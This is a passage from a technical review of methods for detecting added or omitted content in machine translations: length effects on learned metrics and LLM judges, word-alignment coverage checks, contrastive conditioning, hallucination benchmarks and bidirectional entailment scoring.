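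Dahan and colleagues tested five metrics that use a reference translation (BLEU, chrF, BERTScore, COMET and MetricX-24) and three that don't (CometKiwi, MetricX-24-QE and GEMBA-MQM). GEMBA-MQM prompts an LLM to list MQM errors, and the LLM in this test was again GPT-4o-mini.

With one-sentence windows, nearly all the metrics scored between 90 and 100 per cent on removed, repeated and shuffled sentences, partly because removing or shuffling sentences leaves source sentences paired with text that doesn't translate them, which is easy to detect. Accuracy generally fell as the windows grew. On removed sentences, GEMBA-MQM scored about 90 per cent with one-sentence windows, 93 per cent with three and 75 per cent with nine. Failing a quarter of the time is a poor result because the damaged copies had lost about a fifth of their sentences, a far larger change than a three-word insertion.

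MetricX-24-QE was the outlier. With one-sentence windows, it scored below 50 per cent on repeated sentences, meaning it usually gave the better score to the copy with the duplicates. For Aya 23's French translations, its accuracy rose from 40 per cent with one-sentence windows to 81 per cent with three-sentence windows. Dahan and colleagues suggest that doubling the length of the output lowers the predicted penalty. But they also found that MetricX penalties rise with longer input, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation, so the cause remains unclear.

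CometKiwi reacted to the harmless changes more than to the lexical ones:

| Change to the translation | One sentence | Nine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Split sentences (harmless) | 68% | 85% |
| Mixed past tenses | 32% | 52% |
| Synonyms for repeated words | 38% | 58% |
| Swapped conjunctions | 34% | 50% |

The figures show how often CometKiwi scored the original above the changed copy. More context improved the results for all three lexical changes, but even with nine sentences they were close to guessing. With more context, CometKiwi also increasingly penalized the split sentences, which need no correction.

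Metrics with a reference did better on some lexical changes, but often only because the new wording didn't match the reference. When GPT-4o-mini replaced a repeated word, the original wording appeared in the reference 56 per cent of the time and the replacement only 4.5 per cent, so BLEU and chrF gave many of the altered copies lower scores whether or not the meaning had changed.

Dahan and colleagues recommend windows of about three sentences as the best compromise. I think the case for three is weaker for factual insertions. A detector can already detect an insertion such as "at six hospitals" by comparing one sentence with its source, and neighboring sentences are mainly useful for checking whether they support the detail. Doc-COMET provides that context without scoring the neighbors.

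MetaDocEval doesn't test this directly, as none of its changes is a factual insertion. Its documents averaged only 11.3 sentences, so a nine-sentence window covered most of a typical document, and the results don't show what happens across 400 sentences. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model even when it came out in 2024. Dahan and colleagues acknowledge that GEMBA-MQM's decline may partly reflect the model and prompt they chose.

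### Longer input changes the score

Even a correct translation's score changes with the length of the window. In MetaDocEval, MetricX-24-QE's average penalty for the same undamaged translations rose from 2.05 with one-sentence windows to 5.10 with nine-sentence windows, while CometKiwi's score fell only from 0.82 to 0.78. A threshold that works for single sentences will therefore not work for longer windows, and a short final window will get an unfairly good MetricX score.

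Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, isolated this effect with professionally edited translations that they treated as error-free. They started with the first segment of each document, one or two sentences long, and added the next four one at a time. All six metrics they tested gave the longer passages lower scores in all ten language pairs. On a scale where a minor error costs 4 points and a major error costs 20, five segments scored lower than one by the following amounts:

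| Metric | Drop, by language pair |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24, QE mode | 4.0 to 8.0 points |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to list MQM errors | 1.8 to 8.6 points |

A few of these points may reflect real minor flaws, since even professional editors miss things. For MetricX, Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to training data with too few long, error-free examples. Adjusting the training scores for length largely removed the problem.

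They also planted an error in the first segment and tracked MetricX's score as they added correct text after it. The score kept falling as the passage grew when the error was minor, much as it did for error-free text, but changed less when the error was major. This suggests that MetricX can still detect a major error when a few correct sentences follow it, but all the passages were under 500 tokens.

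LLM judges also list too few errors when the input is longer. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, gave six LLMs the same WMT 2024 translations as separate segments, as whole documents and in groups of five documents. These inputs averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, counting source and translation together. The judges found fewer errors per document as the input got longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists for whole documents averaged about 300 tokens, while its lists for a document's separate segments added up to about 1,000.

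This doesn't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose a judge marks one error in each segment when it sees them separately, but only three in a passage of five segments. The passage gets a worse total than a single segment, even though the judge would have marked five errors in the same text split up. A long document can therefore collect false alarms while the judge misses a real insertion.

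Domhan and Zhu suspect that LLMs have seen few very long answers. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, 99 per cent of responses were shorter than 516 tokens, and a complete list of errors for a long document has to be much longer than that. They tested several remedies:

- Giving the judge five worked examples of about the same length as the test document barely increased the number of errors it found, and rankings of translation systems still got worse on long input.
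- Asking for an overall quality score as well as a list of errors did not solve the problem by itself.
- Focus Sentence Prompting (FSP) shows the judge both full documents but asks it to assess one sentence at a time. This kept the number of errors roughly constant at all three lengths.
- Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of different lengths also made its error counts more consistent.

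FSP also improved rankings of translation systems. When DeepSeek-V3 judged five documents at once, it ordered 72.6 per cent of system pairs the same way as the human annotators with the ordinary prompt, and 86.6 per cent with FSP. The FSP run took 156 minutes instead of 46, largely because the model wrote out many more errors.

For factual insertions, FSP looks like the most suitable of these remedies, because it checks every translated sentence separately and lets the judge search the whole source for support. It can't penalize the omission of a whole sentence, since a missing sentence never becomes the focus, so it also needs an alignment check. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) still used FSP to judge literary translations. But Domhan and Zhu didn't test FSP on planted insertions. They measured error counts and system rankings on models from 2024 and early 2025, and their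 longest inputs were groups of unrelated documents totaling only a few pages.

### Separate sentences or the whole document

In *NVIDIA-NeMo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared splitting a document into sentences with scoring it whole. One method aligned the sentences much as SEGALE does, scored each pair with MetricX-24 in QE mode and averaged the results. The other gave the whole document to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open LLM, and asked for a list of MQM errors. They tested both on documents reassembled from WMT 2023 segments.

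The LLM's scores matched the human document scores better than the segment-based method's did, with rank correlations of 0.43 versus 0.33 for English–German, 0.35 versus 0.23 for Hebrew–English, and 0.46 versus 0.29 for Chinese–English. On single segments, MetricX had the higher correlation, 0.387 versus 0.356. Yan and colleagues still chose the segment-based method as their main entry because they considered it more robust across languages.

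The document-level result may partly come from how the human scores were calculated. Each score was the sum of the errors in all of a document's segments, so long documents tended to have worse scores. Qwen3's score was also a sum of errors, while the MetricX method used an average, which doesn't grow with length in the same way. Qwen3 could therefore have had an advantage without finding more of the actual errors.

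Whole-document input has one advantage over sentence pairs. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) notes that local windows may miss problems of global coherence. This matters more for detecting inconsistent terms than for detecting invented details, such as a hospital that isn't in the source.

More recent models still have trouble marking additions in longer segments. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four LLMs with human annotators on the WMT 2023 data. They counted a match when both sides labeled overlapping text as an addition. Against the annotators, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.21, Qwen3.5-397B had 0.16, and GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 had 0.11. The annotators had an F1 of only 0.26 against each other.

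All four models are weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, and three ran with reasoning off or set to low. Almaghout and colleagues also did not vary the length of the input, so their results don't show whether newer judges have stopped missing errors in long documents. They did find a problem for highlighting errors automatically: when the LLMs gave the position of an error as character numbers, at least 80 per cent of the positions were wrong. The software had to search for the quoted words instead and take the first match, which can be the wrong place if a long report repeats the phrase.

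## Finding omissions and additions by checking coverage

Coverage checks look for source content with no counterpart in the translation (omissions) and translated content with no counterpart in the source (additions). Unlike learned quality scores, they detect only these two kinds of error, and they can usually identify the words involved.

The crudest check compares the amount of text in the source and the translation. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a web-based system that rejects an LLM's output only if it has less than 70 per cent of the source's paragraphs and is less than 15 per cent of the source's length. A translation that lost half its text would therefore pass. The rule is meant to catch a model that silently drops most of a passage, and Yu acknowledges that it may miss subtler omissions. Finding an addition as small as three words requires comparing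 the texts word by word.

### Linking the words

Suppose the sentence about the trial comes from a German report: "An der Studie nahmen 240 Patienten teil", or word for word, "In the trial took 240 patients part". The translation is again "The trial enrolled 240 patients at six hospitals." SimAlign, a word alignment method from 2020 that later work often builds on, compares the two in four steps:

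1. A multilingual encoder turns each token of both texts into a vector that reflects its context.
2. The software computes the cosine similarity of every source token with every translated token. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The results form a similarity matrix.
3. It links two tokens if each is the other's closest match.
4. It converts the token links into word links. German words without a link are possible omissions, and English words without one are possible additions.

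With invented similarities, part of the matrix might look like this:

| | Studie | nahmen | 240 | Patienten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trial | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| enrolled | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 240 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| patients | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| six | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| hospitals | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The closest German word to "six" is "240", since both are numbers. But the closest English word to the German "240" is "240", so "six" gets no link. "Hospitals" is closest to "Patienten", but "Patienten" is closer to "patients", so "hospitals" gets no link either. The software can therefore report "six hospitals" as a possible addition.

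A detector can also skip the links and score each word by its best match. DiffAlign, a method from 2023, subtracts the word's highest similarity from 1. "Hospitals" then scores 0.44, "six" 0.42 and "patients" 0.07. But "enrolled", which is a good translation, scores 0.38 because it matches "nahmen" only loosely. A threshold between 0.38 and 0.42 would work for this sentence but probably not for others.

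Correct translations also leave words unlinked. The German verb for taking part can split in two, so once the aligner has linked "nahmen" to "enrolled", "teil" has no partner. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) reduce such false alarms by flagging only runs of consecutive unlinked words. They found that detecting small insertions required a minimum run of two or three words. In the trial sentence, if the aligner links "at" to the German "An", only "six hospitals" remains unlinked, so the check catches it with a minimum of two but not three. Both settings miss a single invented word.

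### Aligning a whole document

Alignment gets harder in a long document because every word has more possible partners. If the German report discusses hospitals on page 40, the invented "hospitals" on page 3 can match that passage and look covered. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) found that SimAlign became clearly less accurate on whole documents. Many of the false links involved repeated names, conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation marks. The paper tests two ways of limiting the search without training.

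MDPAlign assumes that a word and its translation occur at about the same relative position. For token i of m in the source and token j of n in the translation, the distance from the expected position is d = |i/m − j/n|. MDPAlign multiplies their similarity by

exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ = k / max(m, n)

With k set to 150, a match 150 tokens from the expected position in the longer text keeps about 61 per cent of its similarity, and one 450 tokens away keeps about 1 per cent.

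CTFAlign works from coarse to fine. It divides the similarity matrix into a two-by-two grid, averages the similarities in each block and links the blocks with SimAlign's rule. It then keeps only the linked blocks and a margin around them, halves the block size and repeats until each block is a single pair of tokens. This lets it follow a translation that drifts from the expected position.

Wastl and colleagues measured the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect links and 1 when none are right. With LaBSE, a sentence encoder trained on pairs of translations, the average rate on whole documents was 0.341 without limits and 0.248 with CTFAlign. The average for separate sentences was 0.207. On the longest test text, an English–French one with 447 sentences, CTFAlign's error rate was only 0.068. MDPAlign did badly on English–Japanese, where the true links curve away from the expected positions.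 With one encoder, its error rate was above 0.72, compared with 0.60 for SimAlign without limits.

They also asked an LLM, GPT-5.4-mini, to list the links after seeing one worked example. Its error rate ranged from 0.18 to 0.63 on sentences and was at least 0.93 on whole documents in all six language pairs. The experiment tested only a small model on alignment, where it had to give the right number for each of thousands of words, so the results don't show that LLMs can't find additions. Almaghout and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked LLMs for the character positions of errors.

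### The coverage test and how rare the errors are

The alignment texts were clean translations, mostly in the same order as the source, so those error rates don't show what happens to an inserted phrase. To test this, Wastl and colleagues used WMT 2024 translations in which professional translators had marked MQM errors. The researchers labeled each word as part of an addition, part of an omission, or neither, and scored it with DiffAlign.

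The measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong word gets a worse score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Mistranslated words counted as acceptable, so flagging one lowered the AUC.

| Input and method | English–German omissions | English–German additions | Japanese–Chinese omissions | Japanese–Chinese additions |
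|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments, DiffAlign | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| Segments, with CTFAlign | 0.869 | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.779 |
| Documents, DiffAlign | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.733 | 0.763 |
| Documents, with CTFAlign | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.788 | 0.771 |

Longer input lowered scores only slightly. With CTFAlign, the score for English–German additions fell from 0.882 on segments to 0.863 on whole documents. This is an advantage over averaged quality scores, because each word keeps its own score and correct text elsewhere cannot dilute it. Limiting the search helped more with omissions than with additions. On whole Japanese–Chinese documents, it raised the score by 0.055 for omissions and 0.008 for additions.

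An AUC of 0.87 is less impressive than it looks because these errors are so rare. Omissions made up 0.2 per cent of the characters, excluding punctuation, in one language pair and 1.1 per cent in the other. Additions were rarer than omissions in the WMT 2020 translations with MQM marks.

Suppose that 20 words in a 10,000-word translation are wrong, and that the scores of wrong and correct words follow normal distributions with the same spread. At an AUC of 0.867, a threshold that catches ten of the 20 would also flag about 580 correct words. Some of these would be next to each other, so a reviewer would have fewer than 580 places to check, but nearly all of them would be correct.

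Wastl and colleagues also used a benchmark of related Swiss government documents in two languages, where people had marked differences in meaning word by word. Some differences were whole missing or added paragraphs, and others were subtle. CTFAlign gave the best results so far on this benchmark, but its rank correlations with the human marks were still low, at 0.33 for English–German, 0.19 for English–French and 0.35 for English–Italian.

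### Deleting a phrase to see whether it belongs

Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, reason that a translation should contain only the information needed to convey the source. Their method, contrastive conditioning, deletes a phrase from the translation and checks whether the source becomes more probable. If it does, the phrase probably doesn't belong there.

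For the trial sentence, the method works as follows:

1. A parser analyzes the grammar of the English sentence and lists the phrases to test. Each must be a complete branch of the parse tree, form an unbroken stretch and contain a content word, such as a noun or a number. "At six hospitals" qualifies, and so does "240".
2. An English–German translation model computes the probability of the original German sentence given the full English one.
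3. The model repeats this with each phrase deleted in turn.
4. The software flags a phrase if deleting it raises the score.

The score is the average log-probability per token:

score(Y|X) = (1/|Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here X is the English text used as the model's input, and Y is the German text whose probability it computes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the German sentence scores −0.62 given the full translation and −0.41 without "at six hospitals". The second score is closer to zero, meaning the German is more probable without the phrase, so the software flags it. Deleting "240" instead might lower the score to −1.35 because the model could no longer predict the German "240", so the software would not flag that number.

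Vamvas and Sennrich's method finds omissions by deleting phrases from the source and checking whether the translation becomes more probable. In their example, a German translation left out "after landing". To find additions, the method deletes phrases from the translation and checks whether the source becomes more probable, using a model that translates in the reverse direction. It doesn't score the shortened translation itself because deleting words may make a sentence less fluent, which alone could lower its probability.

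Their results on additions were poor. They used mBART50, a multilingual translation model, to check translations from WMT 2020, and two linguists per language pair reviewed samples of the flagged phrases. For omissions, precision was 36.3 per cent in English–German and 13.8 per cent in Chinese–English. For additions, it was 2.3 and 1.2 per cent. Counting phrases flagged as additions that contained other errors raised precision to only 7.4 and 12.0 per cent. Differences in sentence structure between the languages seem to have caused some of the false alarms. However, the method also found coverage errors that all three original MQM annotators had missed.

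These figures are dated, since a stronger translation model could give better probabilities, but the comparison with a trained detector is still useful. Vamvas and Sennrich trained a quality estimation model on artificial additions and omissions, and it did well on an artificial test set. On real translations, it found only 2.9 per cent of the segments with additions in English–German and 4.7 per cent in Chinese–English, while contrastive conditioning found 15.0 and 40.6 per cent.

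A related recent method replaces a fact instead of deleting it. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) check whether a summary covers a fact by swapping that fact in the source for others of the same type and measuring how much the summary's probability changes. If "240 patients" becomes "310 patients" in the source and the probability barely moves, the summary probably left the number out. They tested this on 80 matched pairs of summaries and caution that the score depends on the summary's wording. The method is designed to find omissions. Looking for additions in a translation would mean reversing it by altering each fact in the translation in turn.

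### Detached hallucinations

Sometimes almost nothing in the translation has a counterpart in the source, which researchers call a detached hallucination. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a German fragment about checked documents that was translated into English as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying." This was a known failure of translation systems before LLMs, and several methods can detect it without word links.

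Some methods use the translation model's internals. The simplest is the average log-probability the model gave its output, which tends to be low when the model was uncertain. Another, ALTI, estimates how much each source token contributed to each translated token. If the source contributed little to a translated word, that word may be an addition. A variant called ALTIᵀ measures how much the model used each source token, and low values suggest an omission.

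Other methods use only the two texts. One treats low cosine similarity between the LaBSE vectors of a source sentence and its translation as a sign of error. BLASER-QE also uses sentence vectors, but it is trained on human quality ratings and predicts a score from the vectors.

HalOmi is a benchmark for comparing such detectors. Dale and colleagues translated Wikipedia-style text and online comments with a small version of NLLB, Meta's multilingual translation model, in 18 directions. Sixteen are between English and Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian, Spanish, Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, and the other two are between Spanish and Yoruba. Because hallucinations are rare, they mixed random translations with ones that existing detectors had scored badly. For each language, one professional translator marked the errors and a second reviewed them.

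The translators marked a wrong word as hallucinated only if they could find no plausible connection between it and anything in the source. Otherwise, they marked it as a mistranslation. They graded hallucinations and omissions by length, as one or two words, three or more words, or nearly the whole sentence. "At six hospitals" would fall in the middle grade.

The benchmark measures how often a detector puts two translations with different grades in the right order, so 0.5 is again guessing. It tests omissions only on translations without hallucinations. Averages over all 18 directions were:

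| Method | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ALTI | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| ALTIᵀ | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| OTTAWA word aligner | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These figures come from *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024). Dale and colleagues themselves reported a lower omission score of 0.64 for LaBSE. They also tested COMET-QE, an older learned quality score, which reached 0.75 on hallucinations and 0.59 on omissions.

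Omissions and additions need different evidence. A model can assign high probability to every word it writes and still leave out half the sentence, so its log-probability is weak evidence about omissions. The best method also varies by language. OTTAWA had the best average hallucination score for the high-resource languages, 0.91, but only 0.67 for the low-resource ones, where BLASER-QE was best at 0.79.

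OTTAWA adapts word alignment to this task. Ordinary aligners are designed for correct translations, so they try to match every word. Huang and colleagues add a "null" word to the source and set its distance from every translated word at about the median distance between the real words. The aligner then makes the total distance between matched words as small as possible, matching any translated word that lacks a close enough partner to the null word. On hallucinations, OTTAWA scored 0.79, while SimAlign scored 0.51 with the same vectors. ALTI was better at identifying the exact hallucinated words, with an AUC of 0.78 to OTTAWA's 0.70.

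A detector can score well on average on HalOmi and still miss small insertions, because the benchmark also includes sentences that are almost entirely invented. In one example from Dale and colleagues, the Spanish translation of a sentence about the "Speaker of the House" added "de Representantes" (of Representatives), and every detector they list missed it. That translation had a LaBSE similarity of 0.96 and an average log-probability of −0.39. A correct translation in the same set of examples scored slightly worse on LaBSE (0.95) and much worse on log-probability (−0.74).

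Learned quality scores have trouble with partial errors too. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate what share of the source's meaning each HalOmi translation preserved. CometKiwi XXL and xCOMET-XXL tracked this estimate well for very good and very bad translations but became unreliable when the estimate was between 30 and 80 per cent. The average log-probability from GemmaX2, a translation LLM, rose steadily with the estimate across the whole range. Since GemmaX2 had not produced these translations, a separate open model may be able to supply the probabilities when the translator's own are unavailable. But Gemini's estimate counts only preserved meaning, so a translation that kept everything and added six hospitals that the source doesn't mention could still get 100 per cent.

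LLM translations contain fewer of the repetitive or garbled outputs that older detectors were built to find. Vasileva and Sim describe "minimally detached" output, which is fluent and largely correct apart from a couple of added words. In one case, "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" in the English became North Korea's program in the Dutch. LaBSE represents a whole sentence as one vector, which changes little when most of the sentence is right. In their first experiments, it was inadequate for detecting such small additions. The evidence is thin, as their test set contained only 22 examples among 197 English–Italian segments, but it agrees with the "de Representantes" case.

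### Where coverage checks fail

Languages divide meaning into words differently. Articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs often have no counterpart in a translation, so flagging them all produces too many false alarms to be useful, but ignoring all such function words can miss a lost "not". Idioms are even harder to check. For example, the German "Das ist mir Wurst" means "I don't care", and nothing in the English corresponds to "Wurst" (sausage).

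Negation can cause a coverage check to flag a correct translation and miss a wrong one. *OmniAlign* (2026) includes a case where Chinese expresses the English noun "failure" as "did not succeed". Weaker aligners often link "failure" to the Chinese word for "succeed" and leave the negation unlinked, so a coverage check would flag the "not" as an addition. If the translation wrongly said "succeeded", the same link would cover both words and the check would flag nothing.

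A coverage check can't distinguish an unsupported addition from legitimate explicitation, in which the translation spells out what the source implies. "De Representantes" has no counterpart in the English, but the Speaker of the House does preside over the House of Representatives, and many readers would find the Spanish clearer. Vasileva and Sim encounter the same problem when an LLM spells out an acronym. Even "North Korea" could be justified if the previous sentence named the country. Aligning the whole document might reveal that earlier mention, but limiting the search to nearby text to prevent false links can exclude it.

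For factual checking, the most serious failure of coverage checks is missing a wrong fact that replaces the right one. If the German "240" becomes "420" in "420 patients", the aligner still links the two because both are numbers and play the same role in the sentence. Every word is aligned, so coverage looks perfect. Huang and colleagues describe ordinary aligners linking "cat" to the mistranslation "dog" in the same way. The error in the North Korea example may go undetected for a similar reason, since the aligner can link the added name to "its". Entailment tests are an alternative for such cases because they compare the claims in the sentences.

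Another option is to train a detector on errors of this kind. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) does so for Sinhala–English translation, using artificial examples made by swapping names, distorting numbers or reversing who did what to whom. An encoder receives both sentences and learns to label each English word as hallucinated or not, so it can mark a wrong number as an error even if the number has an obvious counterpart in the source. However, training on artificial examples was also the weakness of the detector trained by Vamvas and Sennrich. Dale and colleagues found a similar problem when they made NLLB hallucinate by weakening its connection to the source. ALTI scored higher than average log-probability on these artificial hallucinations (0.83 versus 0.72) but lower on natural ones (0.74 versus 0.79).

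## Entailment checks in both directions

An entailment check can catch a wrong number, such as "420 patients" instead of 240, that a coverage check misses. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A faithful translation and its source entail each other, and the direction in which entailment fails shows what kind of error occurred.

The German sentence means that 240 patients took part in the trial. The translation "The trial enrolled 240 patients at six hospitals" entails the source, but the source does not entail the translation because the six hospitals are not in the source. The error is therefore an addition. The source entails "The trial enrolled patients", but that translation does not entail the source because the number is missing. "The trial enrolled 420 patients" fails in both directions, provided both sentences give exact totals.

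Mehdad, Negri and Federico (2012), in *Match without a Referee*, applied this logic to translations without references well before today's neural models existed.

### Two directions, one score

The underlying task is natural language inference (NLI). A classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: entailment (e), contradiction (c) and neutral (n), meaning the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. When the source is the premise, the classifier should label the invented hospitals neutral and the 420 patients a contradiction.

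For translation, the classifier is usually a multilingual encoder fine-tuned on labeled sentence pairs. MNLI, a standard English training set, has 433,000 pairs. According to *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), the XNLI dataset includes machine-translated training pairs in 14 more languages, which keep their English labels. A mistranslated pair can therefore have the wrong label.

A detector runs the classifier twice, swapping premise and hypothesis, and often combines the two entailment probabilities into one score. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

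| Translation | Source entails translation | Translation entails source | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 patients | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 240 patients at six hospitals | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| patients | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 420 patients | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The minimum and the product fall close to zero if either direction fails, whereas the mean falls only halfway. None of the three distinguishes additions from omissions, so a detector for additions should keep the first column separate.

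*Machine Translation Evaluation Using Bi-directional Entailment* (Khobragade, Patel and colleagues, 2019) multiplies odds instead of probabilities, where odds = P/(1 − P). This greatly enlarges differences between probabilities close to 1. Two probabilities of 0.99 give 99 × 99 = 9,801, while the correct translation in the table gets only 1,176. In an average over many sentences, the pairs with the most confident predictions would outweigh all the others and hide an insertion.

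### Splitting a long text

NLI models learn from short sentences and do badly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the source document. When the NLI model was given the entire document and summary, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the classifier on every pair. If E(i, j) is the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the score is

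S = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

The maximum for each summary sentence is its entailment score against the best evidence for it. In the example, the three maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The overall score is their mean, 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence is unsupported. In a long translation, the list of maxima is more useful than the mean, because one low value barely changes the mean of many sentences.

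To adapt SummaC to translation, a detector can use source sentences as premises and translated sentences as hypotheses to look for additions, then swap them to look for omissions. Comparing all pairs in a 400-sentence report takes 160,000 classifier runs per direction. Sentence alignment can cut this to a few nearby candidates per sentence, which also lowers the risk of mistaking a passage about another trial for support.

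Laban and colleagues tested SummaC on six sets of English news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50 per cent. SummaC reached 72.1 per cent, and a version that learns from the whole distribution of entailment scores reached 74.4. A classifier given whole texts reached 61.3, and the best method based on questions and answers reached 69.4.

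The premise also has to be long enough to support everything in the hypothesis. Accuracy fell when Laban and colleagues compared a whole summary with one document sentence at a time, since no single sentence is likely to support all of it. For the same reason, when a translator merges two source sentences, the premise needs to include both.

Claim-level methods divide the text further. An LLM rewrites each sentence as a list of atomic claims, and a second model checks each claim against the source. A common score, which the 2023 method FActScore made popular, is the share of supported claims:

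F = (1/K) × Σₖ supported(aₖ)

K is the number of claims, and supported(aₖ) is 1 if the source supports claim aₖ and 0 otherwise. The trial sentence might be split into "The trial enrolled patients", "There were 240 patients", "Enrollment took place at hospitals" and "There were six hospitals". The source supports two of the four, so F = 0.5, and the unsupported claims show which detail was invented.

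Everything depends on the split. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that each claim contain at most one checkable assertion, that the claims together cover the sentence, that every named entity survive, and that no two claims be near-paraphrases. If the splitter drops the hospitals, the checker never sees the error. *DecMetrics* (2025) measures that risk by merging the claims again and computing the entailment probability between the merged text and the original:

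completeness = P(supported | original, merged claims)

A high value means only that the split is complete, not that the claims are faithful to the source.

Splitting sentences into claims also creates more chances for false alarms. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used an LLM to split 4,903 summary sentences into 23,121 claims, or 4.7 per sentence. At that rate, a 400-sentence translation yields almost 1,900 claims. If the checker wrongly rejects one supported claim in a hundred, a reviewer gets about 19 false alarms in addition to any real insertions. These methods were developed for summarization, and there is very little evidence that they work between a source and its translation.

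### Tests on translation

The early studies measured how well their scores agreed with human ratings, not how well they detected particular errors. *Robust Machine Translation Evaluation with Entailment Features* (Padó, Galley and colleagues, 2009) compared translations with references. Mehdad and colleagues compared them only with the source. Their English–Spanish system counted matching phrases and grammatical relations in the two texts and learned to predict human scores from the counts. On 16,000 translations rated for quality, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.485, compared with 0.479 for an existing quality estimation system and 0.271 for METEOR, the best of three reference-based metrics. On 703 translations rated only for adequacy, its correlation was 0.413, below BLEU's 0.466.

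Khobragade and colleagues used a neural classifier instead, but their metric again requires reference translations. Its average correlation with human rankings of systems on WMT 2017 data was 0.956, compared with 0.932 for BLEU. These correlations measure how well a metric ranks whole systems, so they provide little evidence about whether it can find one wrong sentence.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, came closer to that task. They multiplied the two entailment probabilities for 3,415 suspicious German–English translations, of which annotators had marked 323 as hallucinations. The ROC AUC was 0.909, similar to 0.917 for LaBSE sentence similarity and well above 0.702 for COMET-QE. But at a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the hallucinations, only 24 per cent of the flagged translations were hallucinations. The study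 also tested detached hallucinations rather than small insertions.

In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tested metrics on small changes. They translated German, French, Chinese and Japanese sentences into English with Google Translate, then damaged the results, for example by changing a number, name or pronoun or by reversing a negation. A metric passed if it scored a human translation above the damaged one. This test is hard because the damaged version often follows the source's wording more closely than the human one. On errors of meaning, their better cross-lingual NLI metric passed 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for reference-free COMET.

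In the version of the test with references, the NLI metrics improved most on the standard metrics for names, numbers, pronouns and negation, while the standard metrics were most competitive on additions and omissions. The additions were also crude, made by joining a random noun to an existing one with "and". The same NLI metric correlated poorly with ordinary human ratings of individual sentences, at 0.149 against COMET's 0.620. It barely reacts to clumsy language, which lowers human ratings, but a drift detector doesn't need to catch clumsy language.

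Chen and Eger therefore combined the two kinds of metric in a weighted average. An NLI weight of 0.2 improved reference-free metrics by about 6 to 7 per cent on the damaged translations. The best overall combination for evaluating translations without a reference was COMET with an NLI weight of 0.3.

Wang and Hu (2026) ran a more recent test in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*. They took short English statements from a commonsense benchmark, reversed each one by adding or removing "not", and translated both versions separately. If the two translations were identical, at least one had to be wrong. With NLLB-3.3B, this happened in 113 of 710 Swahili pairs. Wang and Hu then checked how often each detector accepted the shared translation for both opposite statements. LaBSE did so 78 times and COMET-QE did so 28 times. Round-trip NLI, which first translates the output back into English,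 did so three times. Direct NLI, which compares the source with the translation, never did.

This result favors NLI, but nobody checked how many correct translations of these statements it would also reject. A second experiment gives both sides. Wang and Hu set each detector's threshold so that it accepted at least 90 of 100 human translations. They then tried it on 100 new ones and on 39 pairs in which they had inserted "not" into the English source only:

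| Detector | Spanish, correct (of 100) | Spanish, negated (of 39) | Yoruba, correct (of 100) | Yoruba, negated (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct NLI | 89 | 5 | 92 | 37 |
| Round-trip NLI | 91 | 12 | 86 | 30 |
| LaBSE | 82 | 26 | 85 | 28 |
| COMET-QE (2020) | 93 | 38 | 90 | 35 |

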